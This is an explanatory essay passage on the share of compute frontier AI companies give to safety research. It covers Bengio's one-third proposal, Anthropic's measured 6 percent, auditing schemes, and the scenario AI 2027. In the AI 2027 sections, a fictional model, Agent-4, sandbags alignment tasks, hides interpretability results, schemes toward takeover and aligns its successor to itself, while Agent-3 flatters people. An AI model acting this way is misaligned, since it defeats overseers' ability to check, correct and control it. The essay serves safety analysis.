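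Bengio and Hinton's group argued that making models bigger would not solve safety problems, which need their own research. Few people had worked on many of these problems, so more research might well make progress. The group cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more on safety than companies did in 2023, but they don't explain why the share should be a third of the budget rather than a fifth or a half. The group came closest to justifying the number when it said that a third would make safety funding "comparable" to capabilities funding. If the rest of the budget all went to capabilities, safety would get one dollar for every two spent on capabilities.

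The proposal covers much more than alignment. Bengio and colleagues list interpretability, honesty and how models behave in unfamiliar situations, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks to society, and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns. A company could meet the target while doing hardly any alignment research. The target is also a third of a budget that includes salaries, so a company that meets it may not be devoting a third of its compute or AI labour to this work.

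Stuart Russell, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Much of the paper does propose such regulation, including licensing, audits and legal liability. But the one-third figure appears in a separate part about research, as a request to companies and funders, and the paper proposes no law to enforce it.

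### What Anthropic has measured

About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This figure, which comes from Anthropic, is the most informative recent one on how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents.

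The denominator leaves out compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic, like the invented developer, used half of its compute for research, safety research would have had about 3 percent of its total compute.

Anthropic calls the 6 percent a conservative estimate. It did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety, or the compute for the classifiers that screen its models' use. It also argues that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so 6 percent understates its overall effort on safety. This argument seems right while people do much of the thinking, since a compute budget doesn't include researchers' salaries. It will be less convincing as AI takes over the work, because the thinking will then use compute too.

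Two reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports that safety's share was about 12 percent when Anthropic counted only AI research done by AI. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI labour, the number that matters most when AI does the research, was twice its share of research compute overall. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent measures how much compute went to AI-driven research, not how much of that compute went to safety. The 6 percent is the safer number to use, since both accounts agree on it.

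How to divide AI labour is already a practical question at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude was leading about 26 percent of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. It was not yet doing any of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from July and used copies of Claude to judge how far each kind of task was automated, so the figures depend partly on Claude's assessment of itself.

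Anthropic's figure covers a single week. If a large training run had started or ended that week, safety's percentage would have changed even if the safety teams had done nothing differently. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent verification. For OpenAI, the most specific figure is still the 1 to 2 percent of compute that the New Yorker reported for the Superalignment team. That figure covers only one team, which no longer exists, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

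Published research is a poor substitute for such figures. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* notes that companies publish little of their capabilities work on language models, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models. Counting papers therefore makes safety look like a smaller share of DeepMind's work than of its rivals' work, whatever each spends on it.

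Bengio and colleagues asked for a third, more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent. The true gap could be smaller, because their third includes salaries and many kinds of work that Anthropic left out, but those omissions would have to be very large to raise 6 percent to 33. Anthropic's figure is much higher than the 0.1 percent of AI labour that Cotra's imagined company puts on safety, but that company is in the middle of an intelligence explosion and has much stronger reasons to cut safety work.

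### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and its commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company can have all of these and still give alignment almost no compute.

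Cotra describes two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as focused on transparency and protecting whistleblowers. Such laws can reveal that a company has stopped doing safety research, but they don't require it to do a minimum amount.

### A promise for later or a minimum now

There is a good case for waiting before fixing a minimum. Nobody knows yet which alignment methods AI researchers will be best at, and compute gets cheaper. A company that commits to a number today may spend a lot on work that turns out not to matter.

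*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* offers some evidence that committing early does little harm. In its economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe. If the rule is a constant share for safety, setting that share before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than setting it afterwards, unless safety research also advances capabilities. That exception is large in practice, since much of the work that companies are keenest to fund does both. The model also assumes that the regulator can hold the company to the rule, so it can't show that a voluntary minimum would survive.

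The effect of a minimum also depends on where the extra compute comes from. The invented developer uses 500,000 units for research, of which 10,000 go to alignment and 490,000 to capabilities. Suppose a law requires a third of research compute to go to alignment. If the developer keeps its research budget fixed, alignment rises to about 167,000 units and capabilities research shrinks by 32 percent. But the developer could instead take 235,000 units from its customers, nearly half of their compute, and give them to alignment. Alignment would then have 245,000 of 735,000 research units, which is also a third, and capabilities research would go as fast as before.

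The developer could instead relabel just under a third of its capabilities research as alignment, without moving any chips. It might not have to lie, because many projects are borderline, such as teaching models to follow instructions or to stop cheating on tests. The incentive to relabel grows with the size of the quota, so developers may report their alignment work more honestly under a minimum of 5 percent than under a minimum of 33 percent.

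A quota can also lead to wasted work. A safety team that has to use far more compute than it has good ideas for might repeat experiments or run tests on needlessly large models. If the chips come from capabilities research, the waste slows that research, but alignment gains little. AI labour partly reduces the problem, because a company no longer has to find thousands of human alignment researchers before it can use the compute, but someone still has to decide what the AI researchers should study and whether their results are any good.

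Companies could combine the two approaches by fixing a minimum now that takes effect later. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with few readers, proposes that companies give safety 25 percent of their compute once models score 205 on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210. The 25 percent comes from nuclear plants, where the post puts safety at 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The analogy is weak because a plant's builders spend that money on known protections, while alignment researchers are still looking for theirs.

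A trigger answers the complaint that companies promise only to do something at some point, but 205 is late. According to the post, every five points used to mean a doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that still held, models at 205 would be able to do tasks more than a hundred times as long as GPT-6 Astra can, and would be only five points from outperforming the experts. A company could also delay the trigger by not releasing its best model, unless the promise covered internal models too. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal test scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, which would help prevent this.

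The promises, proposals and measurements so far use different totals and different periods:

| Source | Share for safety | Fraction of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, proposal | At least a third | AI research and development budget | No date |
| ptd, proposal | 25%, then rising | Compute | Once models score 205 on ECI |
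| Anthropic, measurement | About 6% | AI research and development compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 |

### Checking a share

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is true of total compute, but the division between safety and capabilities is much harder to check. Cotra doubts that a law requiring half of all compute to go to safety could work at present. She imagines auditors asking each team leader what they are working on, and thinks regulators lack the technical depth to judge the answers.

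*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. Dean and Larsen want to limit capabilities research to slow AI development, but most of their method would also work for checking a minimum for alignment. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the person responsible, and the code or data involved. For work by AI agents, the log would show which agent started each job. The company would convert its use of different chips to a common unit, and people and AI systems would together sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the results about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

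Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this strict definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They argue that a company under a limit will adjust and rename its projects to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. They would ignore work that uses very little compute. A minimum for alignment needs to be equally strict about what counts, because a company could rename capabilities research as alignment to meet it. The drawback is that some valuable alignment research, such as better training from human feedback, wouldn't count, and a company that cared only about meeting the minimum would have a reason to do less of it.

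Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company has mislabelled a fraction *p* of that compute, the chance that at least one of the 30 is a mislabelled project is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45 percent if a fiftieth is, though six fresh samples over three months would raise the second figure to about 97 percent. The calculation assumes that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is doubtful for borderline work. Outside researchers could also use the descriptions to judge whether the work was worth doing, which they can't tell from a percentage.

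Small shares of compute are the hardest to verify. Dean and Larsen give an invented example in which capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and other research takes 4 percent, or about 6 percent of research compute, which is similar to Anthropic's figure. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm the change they have in mind, a fall in capabilities research from 66 percent to 20, but could not tell whether alignment had 4 percent or 8.

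A limit on capabilities research might therefore be easier to enforce than a minimum for alignment, but it doesn't guarantee any compute for alignment. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under such a limit, customers get 51 percent of the compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed separate minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research, along with limits on which model a company may use for research.

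The choice of model also matters for an alignment share. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team got the oldest hardware, and a company could likewise give its alignment researchers last year's model while its best one worked on capabilities. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents corrects for old chips but not for an old model. A promise that outsiders could check would have to say that alignment research gets the company's best internal model, and how much compute it gets for running AI researchers and for experiments. It would have to set these amounts as shares of a total that grows with the company and includes chips the company rents or uses through partners. Dean and Larsen list outside compute and mislabelled research among the loopholes that worry them most. The promise would also have to cover a period short enough that the company can't put everything off until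 the last year.

Cotra prefers that companies publish their data rather than report it confidentially to a government agency, because a small agency might not interpret it quickly enough and outside scientists could help if it were public. But companies have commercial reasons to keep details of their research private, and an auditor has to see those details. In September 2026 Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor its compute figures.

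Such evaluators would work at Anthropic by invitation, with no promised share to enforce. They could check whether the 6 percent figure was accurate and report a drop to 2 percent, but they could not prevent it. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include their compute reports first in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They think this would make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully themselves.

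## The 3 percent assumed in the AI 2027 scenario

No company has yet had to divide its AI labour during an intelligence explosion, so any figure for that period is a guess. One of the most detailed guesses accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

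OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. By March 2027 Agent-3 writes code better than any human, and by September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 its successors kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, and humans stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible.

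### Three percent of what

Dean's compute forecast, published with the story, divides a leading company's compute into training runs, internal workloads, serving customers and monitoring. The internal workloads are generating training data with existing models, running experiments and running AI researchers. Dean assumes that alignment gets 5 percent of the compute for these workloads in 2024 and 3 percent from 2026 onwards, while capabilities gets the rest. He doesn't give alignment's share of all compute or the amount it gets, but both can be calculated from his other figures. The first four rows below are his, and the last three are derived from them. His figures for late 2027 assume the story's race ending.

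| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Internal workloads, as a share of all compute | 25% | 28% | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| Alignment, as a share of internal workloads | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Monitoring, as a share of all compute | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Alignment, as a share of all compute | 1.25% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
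| Alignment, as a share of internal workloads and training runs | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Alignment, in H100-equivalents | 3,000 | 11,000 | 36,000 | 99,000 | 280,000 |

Between 2024 and late 2027, alignment's compute grows about 90-fold (60 × 2.5 × 0.6). Total compute grows 60-fold and the fraction used for internal work grows about 2.5-fold, while alignment's share of internal work falls to 0.6 of its earlier level. By late 2027, alignment has more compute than Dean estimates OpenAI used for everything in 2024.

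Compute for internal capabilities work grows even faster, about 150-fold. This work gets 19 chips for every alignment chip in 2024 and 32 in late 2027. If alignment had kept its 5 percent share, it would have about 470,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027 instead of 280,000. This loss is substantial but small compared with the growth in total compute.

Alignment's share of internal workloads falls and then stays flat, but its share of all compute falls until 2026 and then doubles, because OpenBrain moves compute from customers and training runs into internal work. The 3 percent figure alone doesn't show that increase.

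Dean's totals have held up well so far. He modelled the leading company on OpenAI and expected it to use 1 million H100-equivalents on average in 2025. That fits Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute, which rise from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, its average for the year will be close to the 4 million Dean forecast.

The 3 percent has much weaker support. Dean labels the whole section on compute usage "a best guess not an informed forecast". He sets out to justify each row of his table and explains the rows for training, experiments and customers, but he gives no reason for alignment's 5 percent in 2024 or its fall to 3 percent. His only comment seems to be a footnote, probably meant for this row, that the figure spikes in the slowdown ending, but he doesn't say how high.

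Anthropic gave safety research 6 percent of its research and development compute in July 2026, which is the best available check on Dean's forecast, though a rough one. The closest equivalent in the forecast is alignment's share of internal workloads and training runs together, which is 1.3 percent for 2026. Anthropic's figure is more than four times as high, even though it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities. But safety research is a broader category than alignment, and OpenAI may differ from Anthropic. The comparison suggests that Dean's figure is low for at least one leading company today, but it doesn't show what that company would do with a rival two months behind.

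Dean's monitoring figures are also uncertain. In late 2027, serving customers takes 13 percent of all compute and running AI researchers takes 6 percent. His rule of thumb is that monitoring takes a twentieth of that compute, or about 1 percent of the total, but his table has 4 percent. A footnote in the story about September 2027 also uses 1 percent. OpenBrain would use twice as much compute on monitoring as on alignment at 4 percent, and half as much at 1 percent.

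### What the share buys in June 2027

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments. Its progress multiplier is 10, which means it makes about as much progress on algorithms in a month as it would in ten months without AI help. The research would go half as fast without human researchers.

AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the 250,000 copies work on alignment. If alignment gets 3 percent of AI labour, the same as its share of internal compute, it has 7,500 copies. The scenario equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March with 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. At that rate, 7,500 copies are equivalent to nearly 1,900 of those sped-up coders. If alignment also gets 3 percent of the experiment compute, it has about 68,000 H100-equivalents for experiments. That is more than three times as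 much as a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, which was 20,000 H100-equivalents.

OpenBrain has only about ten human researchers on the project who have spent at least a year thinking about how to align superhuman AI. They can get experiments coded very quickly, but they have to judge the results themselves because they can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. People need several days to check a day of Agent-3's work. If that means the work of a single copy, ten people could keep up with only a handful of the 7,500 copies. Agent-2, an older model, helps them, but it understands the work less well than Agent-3 does.

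A larger alignment share would therefore add AI labour, which OpenBrain already has in abundance. Doubling the share to 6 percent would give the team 15,000 copies and twice the experiments, but the number of people able to judge the results would stay at ten. The extra labour would help most where a computer can check the answer. This is why Agent-3 passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, but on vaguer questions it tells people what they want to hear.

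OpenBrain's plan is much the same as the one OpenAI announced in 2023, and AI 2027 names Leike and Sutskever as the plan's source. OpenBrain partly succeeds in aligning Agent-3, which isn't plotting against anyone but cares more about impressing OpenBrain than about being right. OpenBrain's alignment check is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour fits both a model that has absorbed its rules and one that is waiting for a better moment to break them. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to align the next model anyway.

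The team has plenty of ideas for tests. It wipes Agent-3's memory and gives it the same problem in a different framing to see whether the answers agree. It stages situations in which Agent-3 appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. It also deliberately trains misaligned models and finds that its methods can't correct the worst of them, which behave well in training and tests but very differently in use.

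The progress multiplier covers only progress on algorithms, and AI 2027 gives no matching figure for alignment. It therefore doesn't calculate whether alignment at 3 percent would fall behind capabilities, or whether a higher share would let it keep up. The multiplier rises from 10 in June to 50 in September, while alignment's compute grows only about 50 percent between those two quarters of Dean's forecast. Whether that is a problem depends on how much harder each new model is to align, which AI 2027 describes but doesn't quantify.

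### How alignment fails in the race ending

The two endings share the same history until October 2027, including the 3 percent, and OpenBrain catches Agent-4 before they diverge. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise shouldn't help copies that are doing their best, so this suggests they were holding back and the noise interfered with that. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

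With only a small share of the compute, the alignment researchers produce a warning before it is too late. Their evidence is inconclusive because the detectors also raise false alarms. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do, and in the race ending it votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the leaders are easily persuaded that the problem is solved.

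The AI Futures Project thinks a real company could very plausibly fail to catch such a model. Its best guess is that a real company would make as much effort as OpenBrain, but it says the true level could easily be much higher or lower. The share spent on alignment might matter most here, since a company that spent far less than OpenBrain might never get the warning.

OpenBrain's attempt to align Agent-4 had already failed by then, and AI 2027 gives two reasons. OpenBrain and the copies of Agent-3 couldn't tell success from failure, and the decision-makers were unwilling to give up performance for safety. More compute might have helped with the first problem by making better tests possible. It wouldn't have directly helped with the second, though leaders who gave alignment much more compute would probably also have been more willing to accept a weaker model.

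Once Agent-4 does the research, sabotage makes the share an even worse guide to alignment progress. Agent-4 deliberately does badly on the small part of alignment research that it thinks could solve the problem or expose its scheming, and does most of the rest as instructed. If the sabotaged part were a tenth of the work, Agent-4 could do the rest properly and still keep OpenBrain from solving alignment. Raising the share from 3 percent to 30 would give OpenBrain ten times as many genuine results, but only on questions that don't threaten Agent-4.

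Agent-4 also has an alignment problem, since it wants its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. It starts with the same poor understanding of how AI systems acquire goals, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and it succeeds within about two months. AI 2027 evidently assumes that a very large amount of AI labour can solve this kind of problem when the systems doing the work want to solve it.

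Aligning Agent-5 is easier for Agent-4 than for OpenBrain in some ways. Agent-4 can build copies of itself into its designs, and it avoids most of the hard questions about its own values by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. But much of the research is the same as what OpenBrain wants, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly. An auditor who sorted OpenBrain's computing jobs by topic would probably count this work as alignment research, which would raise the company's alignment share even though a misaligned AI was using the work to make its successor misaligned too.

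### What changes in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and catch them contradicting one another. Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inside of AI models and has been hiding the results. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models.

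The enlarged team can pursue dozens of lines of research in parallel. Most resources go to the approach of making models reason in plain English and not training them to make that reasoning look nice. The first resulting model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice if it started to plot. Hundreds more alignment researchers join, and by January 2028 the team has used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Safer-2 then helps build more capable successors.

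According to the AI Futures Project, AI systems still do most of the thinking and all of the coding, and hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. People read the experiment reports and argue about what to do next because they don't fully trust the AIs. The additional experts are valuable partly because they let OpenBrain use more of the AI labour it already has.

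The slowdown ending gives one explicit figure for alignment's share of compute. An appendix lists techniques that OpenBrain might use to train Safer-2, including spending more of the compute budget on alignment training, "e.g. 40% instead of 1%". This looks like the spike that Dean mentions, but it probably has a different denominator. The 1 percent and the 40 percent are most likely shares of training compute, because the list is about how to train one model, and earlier in the story only a small portion of Agent-4's training was aimed at making it honest.

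If the change from 1 to 40 percent refers to training compute, it barely shows up in Dean's 3 percent, because he counts training runs separately from internal workloads. In his forecast for late 2027, training takes 20 percent of the company's compute. One percent of training compute is therefore 0.2 percent of the total, and 40 percent is 8 percent of the total, over four times what alignment gets from internal workloads. If the 40 percent refers to all compute, alignment would get about twenty times its late-2027 share. The number is only an example, and there is no explanation of why it should be 40 rather than 10 or 80.

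It is also debatable whether all of this compute would go to research, since using a known method to make a finished model honest is part of building a product. But OpenBrain doesn't have such a method at first. It trains many models that turn out misaligned, reads their reasoning to find out how they are misaligned, and changes the training, so many of the training runs are also experiments.

In this ending, the President also uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. Even if alignment's share of OpenBrain's compute stayed the same, this would raise the compute for alignment from about 280,000 to about 710,000 H100-equivalents, starting from Dean's figures for late 2027.

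The two endings are a poor test of how much the alignment share matters. The share probably rises in the slowdown ending, but OpenBrain also has more experts, more compute, a model whose reasoning people can read, no saboteur, and leaders willing to lose their lead for a while. The authors wrote both endings, so even a cleaner comparison would only show what they expect to happen.

### How much the good ending depends on luck

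*AI 2027* presents the slowdown ending as its authors' best guess at how humanity might muddle through, not as a plan, and says the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. The group behind the scenario has more recently proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026).

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said the good ending is fragile because OpenBrain has only a few months of lead. That is too little time to test properly whether its improvements work, though they happen to. Lifland and his co-authors tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which two or three months are not enough to solve alignment, but the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. In their view, then, a company might move its compute to alignment and still run out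 of time.

Lifland also said that the authors did much of the work on the compute figures early, more or less copied the results into the story, and could adjust the numbers later without changing the story very much. The plot is consistent with this, since the committee could have held the same vote on the same evidence if Dean had written 2 percent or 5 percent.

The 3 percent has attracted little public discussion. A LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, repeats the line about 40 percent but criticises a different assumption. It argues that models which reason in readable English may never become good enough at AI research to do the work of Safer-1 and Safer-2, in which case OpenBrain would need a new design that is both powerful and readable. The forecast behind this argument extrapolates from models released up to October 2025 and is now out of date.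 But the slowdown ending does depend on readable models, and *AI 2027* says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better than in its story.

The effect of raising only the share would depend on when OpenBrain raised it. In October 2027, a tenfold increase would mostly give more work to Agent-4, which is sabotaging the part of the work that matters. In April, the same increase would have gone to Agent-3, which flatters people but isn't scheming, and whose work people can still partly check. The team could have used it to build better tests before Agent-4 existed, and perhaps to give the committee stronger evidence than a few ambiguous warning signs. The committee voted 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, so changing one vote would have produced a tie, and changing two would have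 stopped Agent-4.

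## An estimate of whether 5 percent could be enough

In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimated whether alignment could keep up on 5 percent of a company's internal compute. *AI 2027* doesn't make that calculation for 3 percent. Greenblatt wrote his estimate quickly, as a comment on LessWrong, and called one of its main inputs a "really stupid guess". The estimate is still worth working through because he puts a number on most of the steps between the share and the outcome, and readers can change the numbers they doubt.

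The comment appeared in a discussion under Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Greenblatt objected that weaker AI systems will probably have done a huge amount of research before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the techniques and understanding will be different. He asked whether the argument would still apply after a million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, had each spent 100 years on the problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much alignment work from AI systems without first pausing or slowing down.

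Greenblatt disagreed, but he admitted that he had never properly analysed whether alignment could keep up on a small share. When he thought through some examples, the situation looked worse than he had assumed, and he expected to end up more worried.

### What the 5 percent covers

Greenblatt supposes that a company always devotes 5 percent of its resources to reducing the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Work that the company would do anyway for commercial reasons doesn't count towards the 5 percent. For example, if reward hacking is spoiling its training runs, the resources to fix that come out of the other 95 percent, though the safety budget might contribute some.

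This way of counting is strict, so useful alignment work would total more than 5 percent. In a later essay, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that commercial incentives will lead companies to do a reasonable fraction of the work needed before people can safely rely on AI systems. He doesn't expect those incentives to produce a robust solution to scheming, because a scheming model looks at least as good to customers as an honest one.

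The resources include employees' time at first, but later only AI labour and compute matter. Greenblatt doesn't say exactly what the 5 percent is a share of, but he seems to mean research resources, excluding the chips that serve customers, because capabilities research gets the other 95 percent. If so, his 5 percent is close to the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety research in July 2026, although Anthropic's category may include work on risks other than takeover.

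He also assumes that the company never spends more than 5 percent or slows down to make time for safety, except in short bursts that average out over a few development cycles. This rules out the possibility that strong evidence of danger, or warnings from the AI systems themselves, might make a company change course, a possibility he considers very important in practice. OpenBrain's decision to shut down Agent-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would break this assumption.

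Greenblatt divides the problem at the handoff, when people leave safety research and its main decisions to AI systems. He calls an AI capable enough for this a Deferable AI, or DAI. It is more capable than an AI that can fully automate AI research, but it may still be worse than top human experts at some tasks. Before the handoff, people have to align the first DAI, with help from weaker AI systems. After it, the DAI has to keep its successors aligned while 95 percent of the resources go to making them more capable.

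### Aligning the first AI fit for handoff

Greenblatt supposes that DAI arrives in late 2030. A year earlier, companies get an AI that codes better than any human, and a year before that, AI already makes AI research labour about three times as productive. He guesses how much AI speeds up safety research in each of those two years, assuming that the AI systems aren't scheming and people can get fairly good work out of them.

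| Period | Calendar time | Average speed of safety research | Research done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to late 2028 | 3 years | Normal | 3 years' worth |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | 1 year | 2.5 times normal | 2.5 years' worth |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | 1 year | 4 times normal | 4 years' worth |
| Total | 5 years | | 9.5 years' worth |

More than two thirds of the research happens in the last two years, when researchers can also study models much closer to DAI. If DAI arrived two years sooner but the final two years were unchanged, the total would be 7.5 years' worth of research. The share of AI labour and compute that goes to alignment isn't an input to these figures, since AI help multiplies whatever safety research people are doing.

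The research can fail in two ways. The first is that DAI turns out to be scheming. Greenblatt assumes that people would then lose control at once, because they have to hand over quickly. He puts the chance of a scheming DAI at about 40 percent before any serious effort to prevent it. He guesses that the 5 percent budget could cut this by a factor of three, to about 15 percent, if the company used it well. He expects AI companies to use it less well, which would leave the risk at 25 percent.

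In the second, DAI isn't scheming but still isn't fit for handoff. To be fit, it needs to have good judgement on questions where nobody can check its answers and to apply its full ability to them. Greenblatt puts the chance of this failure at 20 percent if the company uses the budget well and 60 percent if it uses the budget as he expects.

| | Expected use of the 5 percent | Good use of the 5 percent |
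|---|---|---|
| DAI is scheming | 25% | 15% |
| DAI isn't scheming but is unfit for handoff | 60% | 20% |
| Either failure | 70% | 32% |

The second row gives the risk that remains if DAI isn't scheming, so the chance of avoiding both failures with the expected use is 0.75 × 0.40, or 30 percent. With good use it is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent. The total risk is then 70 percent with the expected use and 32 percent with good use. Greenblatt's own totals were about 70 percent and about 25 percent. His second total is lower, perhaps because he gave it for an ideal use of the budget and the inputs for a good one.

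Both totals assume that the company spends the same 5 percent, so they differ only because of what the safety researchers work on and whether the company acts on the results. Greenblatt's expected case includes safety teams that don't work seriously on the handoff or never carry it out. He thought existing research was not very well targeted at making DAI safe to rely on, though he expected the targeting to improve. He made no estimate for a company that spends 10 percent in the usual way, so we can't tell from his figures how much a larger share would help. A larger share would have to help enormously to match the effect he expects from spending 5 percent well.

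Greenblatt later edited the comment to say that the 60 percent was too pessimistic, but he didn't give a new figure. The gap between the two cases depends heavily on this number. At 40 percent, the total risk with the expected use would fall from 70 percent to 55 percent. At 20 percent, the same as with good use, the total would be 40 percent, and the remaining gap would come only from the higher risk of scheming.

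The 70 percent is also not Greenblatt's forecast for the world. Part of it comes from companies that don't aim for a handoff, and he thinks their other plans would have some chance of working. The calculation also excludes the possibility that companies slow down. In a conversation on the Redwood Research blog, he put the overall chance of a catastrophically bad outcome at 50 percent. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers how the risk varies with the effort that companies and governments make.

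### Keeping up with more capable successors

If the handoff goes well, the aligned DAI has 5 percent of the resources to work out how to align its successors. Greenblatt guesses how much research would be enough by the time AI becomes three standard deviations more capable than DAI. A standard deviation measures the typical spread in ability among people, so three is roughly the distance from an average person to the best in a thousand. If more than 100,000 copies of DAI have done 20 serial years of alignment research by then, with a proportional amount of compute, he assumes they have found a method that works for AI of any ability. Otherwise, he assumes that AI takes over.

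Serial labour is work in which each step depends on the one before, while parallel labour is work that many copies can do at the same time. Twenty serial years means that each of the 100,000 copies does the equivalent of 20 years of human work. Greenblatt assumes that DAI works at 40 times human speed, so this takes half a year. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* is somewhat slower, at 30 times human speed.

That would probably be too slow. Greenblatt thought there was a 65 percent chance that capabilities research would produce AI three standard deviations above DAI within half a year, which leaves a 35 percent chance that alignment is ready in time.

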